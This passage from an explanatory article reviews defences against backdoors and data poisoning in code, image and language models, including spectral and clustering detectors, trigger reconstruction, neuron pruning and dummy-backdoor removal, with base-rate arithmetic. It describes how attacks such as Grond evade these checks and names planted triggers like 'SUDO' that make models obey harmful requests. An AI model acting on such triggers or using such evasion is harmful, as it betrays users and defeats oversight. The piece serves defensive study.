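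The high detection rate is also less impressive than it looks, because Hussain and colleagues tested only triggered programs in which adding the trigger had changed the model's answer. Deleting the trigger was therefore bound to change the answer back, and detection could fail only at the outlier test.

All the triggers were single lines of dead code. If the attacker renames variables throughout the program or formats it in a certain style, no single deletion removes the trigger. If the trigger is an exact program length, deleting any line changes the length, so every deletion could change the answer and none would be an outlier.

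### Poisoned examples that cluster inside the model

Spectral Signatures assumes that poisoned examples have something in common in a model's internal features. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and takes the feature vectors h of all examples with the same label. The program subtracts their average h̄, finds the direction v in which the vectors vary most, and gives each example the score

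score = (v · (h − h̄))²

The defender deletes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the model. Activation Clustering instead sorts the vectors into two groups and treats an unusually small group as poisoned.

A short calculation shows why this gets harder as the poison gets rarer. If a share ε of the examples is poisoned and lies at a distance D from the clean ones, it adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)D² in that direction. For this to exceed the largest natural variance σ², D must be greater than

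σ / √(ε(1 − ε))

That is 4.6σ if 5% of the examples are poisoned, 10σ at 1%, and 63σ at 250 in a million. This may help explain why Spectral Signatures caught about 95% of dead-code triggers in Yang and colleagues' experiment, where 5% of the training set was poisoned, but did little better than chance in Sun and colleagues' comparison, where 1% was. The two experiments also used different tasks.

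SPECTRE is designed to make faint groups of poisoned examples stand out. It estimates how the features of clean examples vary, using a method that a few outliers hardly affect, and rescales the features so that the clean ones vary equally in every direction. This makes poisoned examples conspicuous if they differ in a direction where clean examples vary little. In Luo and colleagues' tests, however, SPECTRE did worse than chance even when the trigger was a visible white square.

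*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests a defence called CT, which looks for poisoned images by deliberately disrupting a network's ordinary learning. CT trains the network on the suspect images mixed with clean images that have random labels. The random labels break the link between what a picture shows and its label, but not the link between the trigger and the target class, because the added images contain no trigger. CT then flags every suspect image for which the network still predicts the label given in the dataset.

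When 250 *BadNets* images were mixed with 49,750 clean ones, CT found all 250 and wrongly flagged only five clean images. When the 250 images came from Xu and colleagues' own attack, Grond, CT found 90 and wrongly flagged 6,738 clean images. Grond builds its faint trigger from features that the network already associates with the target class, so the random labels disrupt the trigger too.

### Ten thousand false alarms

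Suppose a training set of a million files includes 250 poisoned ones, about the number that was enough to implant a backdoor in the 2025 experiments on language models. A detector that flags 95% of poisoned files and 1% of clean ones would flag 238 poisoned files and about 10,000 clean ones, so only 2.3% of the flagged files would be poisoned.

How much this matters depends on what the defender does with the flagged files. Deleting them all would remove 1% of the data and leave 12 poisoned files, far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in those experiments. Having a person read each flagged file for two minutes would take about 340 hours.

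Running a second detector with the same rates on the flagged files would leave 226 poisoned files and 100 clean ones if the two detectors' mistakes were unrelated. Many detectors' mistakes will be related, because a file with strange variable names could set off any test of how natural code looks.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is also optimistic. At its average rate, KillBadCode would flag about 68,000 clean files in a million. Its rule of adding up gains may stop working too, because the totals for innocent tokens grow with the training set, while the total for a trigger in 250 files doesn't. Sun and colleagues tested KillBadCode on poisoning rates from 1% to 50%, at least 40 times the rate in this example.

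Testing a detector on equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples can make it look more precise than it would be on a mostly clean training set. Sun and colleagues report that 96.42% of the examples KillBadCode flagged in one test were poisoned, and that it flagged 3.81% of clean examples. Those figures are consistent with a test set that was half poisoned. The actual training set had 21,854 examples, 1% of them poisoned. At the same detection rates, only about 21% of the examples flagged there would be poisoned.

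### Rebuilding a small trigger

Neural Cleanse works on the finished model, without the training data. It tries to reconstruct the trigger, assuming that it is small. For each class t, it searches for a pattern p and a mask m that turn any clean picture x into

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × p

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel that sets how much of the pattern shows there. The search rewards masks that make the network label x′ as t and penalises large masks. The target class in a backdoored network should need only a small mask, something like the attacker's sticker, while every class in a clean network should need a fairly large one.

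Neural Cleanse then compares the mask sizes:

anomaly score = (median size − size for this class) / (1.48 × median deviation from the median)

It flags a class with a score above 2. For example, if the median trigger size is 60 pixels and the median deviation is 8, a class whose trigger needs only 12 pixels scores about 4.

This threshold can produce many false alarms. If the sizes in a clean network were independent and followed a bell curve, each class would have a 2.3% chance of scoring above 2. At least one class would score that high about 21% of the time with ten classes and 63% of the time with 43. The false alarm in the compression experiments occurred on a network with 43 classes.

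Xu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on 20 ten-class networks that contained Grond, with 5% of the training set poisoned. It flagged five of them, roughly what the calculation predicts for clean networks. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, it flagged one. None of four other reconstruction methods flagged more than five of the 20 at any rate tested.

Any trigger that covers the whole picture violates the assumption that the mask is small. Newer methods search for changes to the network's internal features instead, but they assume that triggered and clean images are well separated in those features.

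### Faint in the picture, conspicuous in the network

Hiding a trigger from people doesn't necessarily hide it from someone who inspects the weights. Xu and colleagues tested 12 existing attacks against 17 defences, including several that repair a network without knowing the trigger. For each neuron, they also measured how much its output changes when the trigger is added to clean images:

change = average of ‖f(x with trigger) − f(x)‖

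Here f is the neuron's output. In the backdoored networks, a few neurons changed far more than the rest. Removing those neurons disabled the backdoor in all ten attacks examined this way, with little loss of accuracy on clean inputs.

Defenders can't use that measurement because it requires the trigger, so practical methods look for similar signs without the trigger. CLP needs no data. It calculates from the weights how strongly each channel (a group of weights that detects one feature) could amplify a small change in its input, and removes the channels far above average. FT-SAM retrains the network on clean images in a way that shrinks unusually large weights.

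These are average attack success rates on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training set poisoned:

| Attack | Trigger | No defence | After pruning (four methods) | After retraining (five methods) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Visible patch | 100% | 33.9% | 29.8% |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 99.4% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| BppAttack | Fewer colour levels | 99.9% | 7.4% | 8.1% |
| Narcissus | Pattern built from the target class's features | 99.6% | 84.5% | 64.2% |
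| Grond | Similar pattern, with the backdoor spread over many neurons | 98.0% | 91.7% | 93.4% |

The defences removed the two barely visible triggers more thoroughly than the visible patch. Xu and colleagues suggest that a network needs stronger internal features to respond to a smaller change in the picture. Narcissus shows that this isn't always true, since a trigger can also use features the network already has. No single defence was reliable. On larger photographs, CLP left WaNet's attack success rate at 99.78%, while FT-SAM reduced it to 0.66%.

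An attacker who controls the training can respond by weakening conspicuous neurons during training, so that the backdoor is spread across many neurons. Grond does this, and removing its most trigger-sensitive neurons also damaged clean accuracy. CLP reduced Grond's attack success rate to 3.97% without this step, but only to 87.89% with it. Someone who only contributes training data can't take this step. It helped WaNet and BppAttack only slightly, which supports the idea that their faint triggers depend on strong internal signals.

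### Recovering triggers from language models

A language model has no short list of classes to check, so the defender usually has to guess the payload. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored language models and tried to recover the triggers, knowing the payload (obeying harmful requests, for example) but not the training data. The triggers they describe were visible words, such as "pls" at the end of the prompt.

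Researchers first tried 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers. The planted word often ranked near the top, though in one model it ranked only in the middle. Many other tokens also made the models obey, because the poisoning had made them easier to manipulate in general.

GCG uses the model's gradients to change a string token by token until the string produces the payload. In this test, it found strings that worked but never the planted trigger. Another method, which measures how sharply a token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusals, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

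Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, trained poisoned models to name their own triggers. The model proposes a trigger, and the program adds it to ten requests and measures the share A on which the payload appears. The reward is

R = (A + A × L) / 2

where L is close to 1 for a short proposal and falls towards 0 for a long one. Further training makes well-rewarded guesses more likely.

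In one experiment, the reward rose from near zero to about 0.8 within 20 training steps, and the model eventually output its exact trigger, "SUDO". Across five backdoors, the best of five guesses overlapped with the real trigger by 54% to 100% on average, compared with at most 0.8% before this training. Retraining the "SUDO" model to refuse when the recovered triggers appeared cut its attack success rate (ASR) from 79.39% to 4.74%.

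The method first retrains the model on reversed copies of its training data, so the defender needs the poisoned data. A simple word count of that data might have found the trigger "SUDO" sooner, because it appeared in 1,000 of the 10,000 original examples.

### Removing a backdoor without finding its trigger

A defender may not need the original trigger. DeCNIP, the method in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), searches for any three tokens that make a model answer harmful requests the way it answers harmless ones. It then compares each neuron's average activity with and without those tokens and weakens the neurons whose activity differs most.

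The recovered strings were mostly gibberish unrelated to the real triggers, but they worked almost as well. Weakening about 0.1% of the neurons cut the original triggers' average attack success rate from 65.2% to 2.5% across five models, and the models kept about 97% of their ordinary performance.

DeCNIP accepts a recovered string only if it reaches 90% of the original trigger's attack success rate, which a real defender wouldn't know. The main results also don't include a false-alarm rate for clean models. GCG finds strings that make models misbehave without recovering a planted trigger, so finding such a string doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor.

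*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* describes how to remove an unknown backdoor by planting a second one. The defender trains the model to obey harmful requests that contain a known word, "BadMagic", and then trains it to refuse those requests. This also removes the unknown backdoor because backdoors with the same payload change a model's internal activity in similar ways. In the later layers, the average changes caused by two triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types.

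On Llama-3.1-8B, the method reduced the attack success rate from 83.8% to 1.0% for a random string trigger, from 92.9% to 7.1% for Shakespearean style, and from 77.8% to 2.0% for a sentence structure. Training the model only to refuse harmful requests left rates of 57.6%, 87.9% and 24.2%, so the dummy backdoor contributed to the reduction. The method hardly changed Llama's general quality score but lowered Mistral's by about half a point out of ten.

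The defender has to guess the payload here too, because a dummy backdoor that made the model insult users didn't reliably remove one that made it obey harmful requests.

| Method | Triggers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-weight search (Hughes and colleagues) | Visible words | Recovered 42% |
| Naming its own trigger (Shen and colleagues) | Words, phrases, a stated year, ten copies of a rare but visible character | 54% to 100% overlap with the trigger |
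| DeCNIP | "BadMagic", "cf", "Discussing OpenAI", a stated year | ASR from 65.2% to 2.5% |
| Dummy backdoor | Random string, writing style, sentence structure | ASR from 78–93% to 1–7% on Llama |

These triggers do not include invisible characters, look-alike letters, code layouts or input lengths. The stated year is the closest to a metadata trigger. The writing-style trigger has no single word for a detector to find. Huang and colleagues used a second backdoor in a similar way, and it did work on location and network-address triggers in most runs.

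The search methods might find a zero-width character if the tokeniser gives it its own token. They test strings, so they can't directly represent a trigger such as "longer than 90 tokens" or "formatted with Yapf". A dummy backdoor depends on a shared payload rather than on the trigger's form, so it is more promising for such triggers, but someone would have to test it.

### From the laboratory to released models

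The researchers planted the backdoors in all these experiments, so the detection rates don't measure how common backdoors are in released models. They also may not predict how well the detectors would work on those models. Hughes and colleagues found that their poisoned models scored anywhere from 7.5 points lower to 10 points higher than cleanly fine-tuned models on TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers. They doubt anyone would deploy a model with such obvious side effects, and a careful attacker would try to avoid them.

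If few released models have backdoors, most alarms could be false, just as they could be when few files are poisoned. Even a trigger that works on the suspect model but not on its base model wouldn't prove that someone planted it deliberately. Hughes and colleagues point out that "Respond Spanish:" also changes a model's behaviour but isn't an attack. Poisoned training files or a record of the training would be stronger evidence.

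Invisible characters in a public code repository can have purposes other than backdoor poisoning. Malware authors can store a program in characters that an editor doesn't display and add a short routine that decodes and runs it. That program does harm when someone runs the file, even if no language model ever trains on it. The characters may also hold a prompt injection. Files count as backdoor poisoning only if they would make a model trained on them respond to a trigger, so the number of files with invisible characters doesn't measure the number of backdoors.
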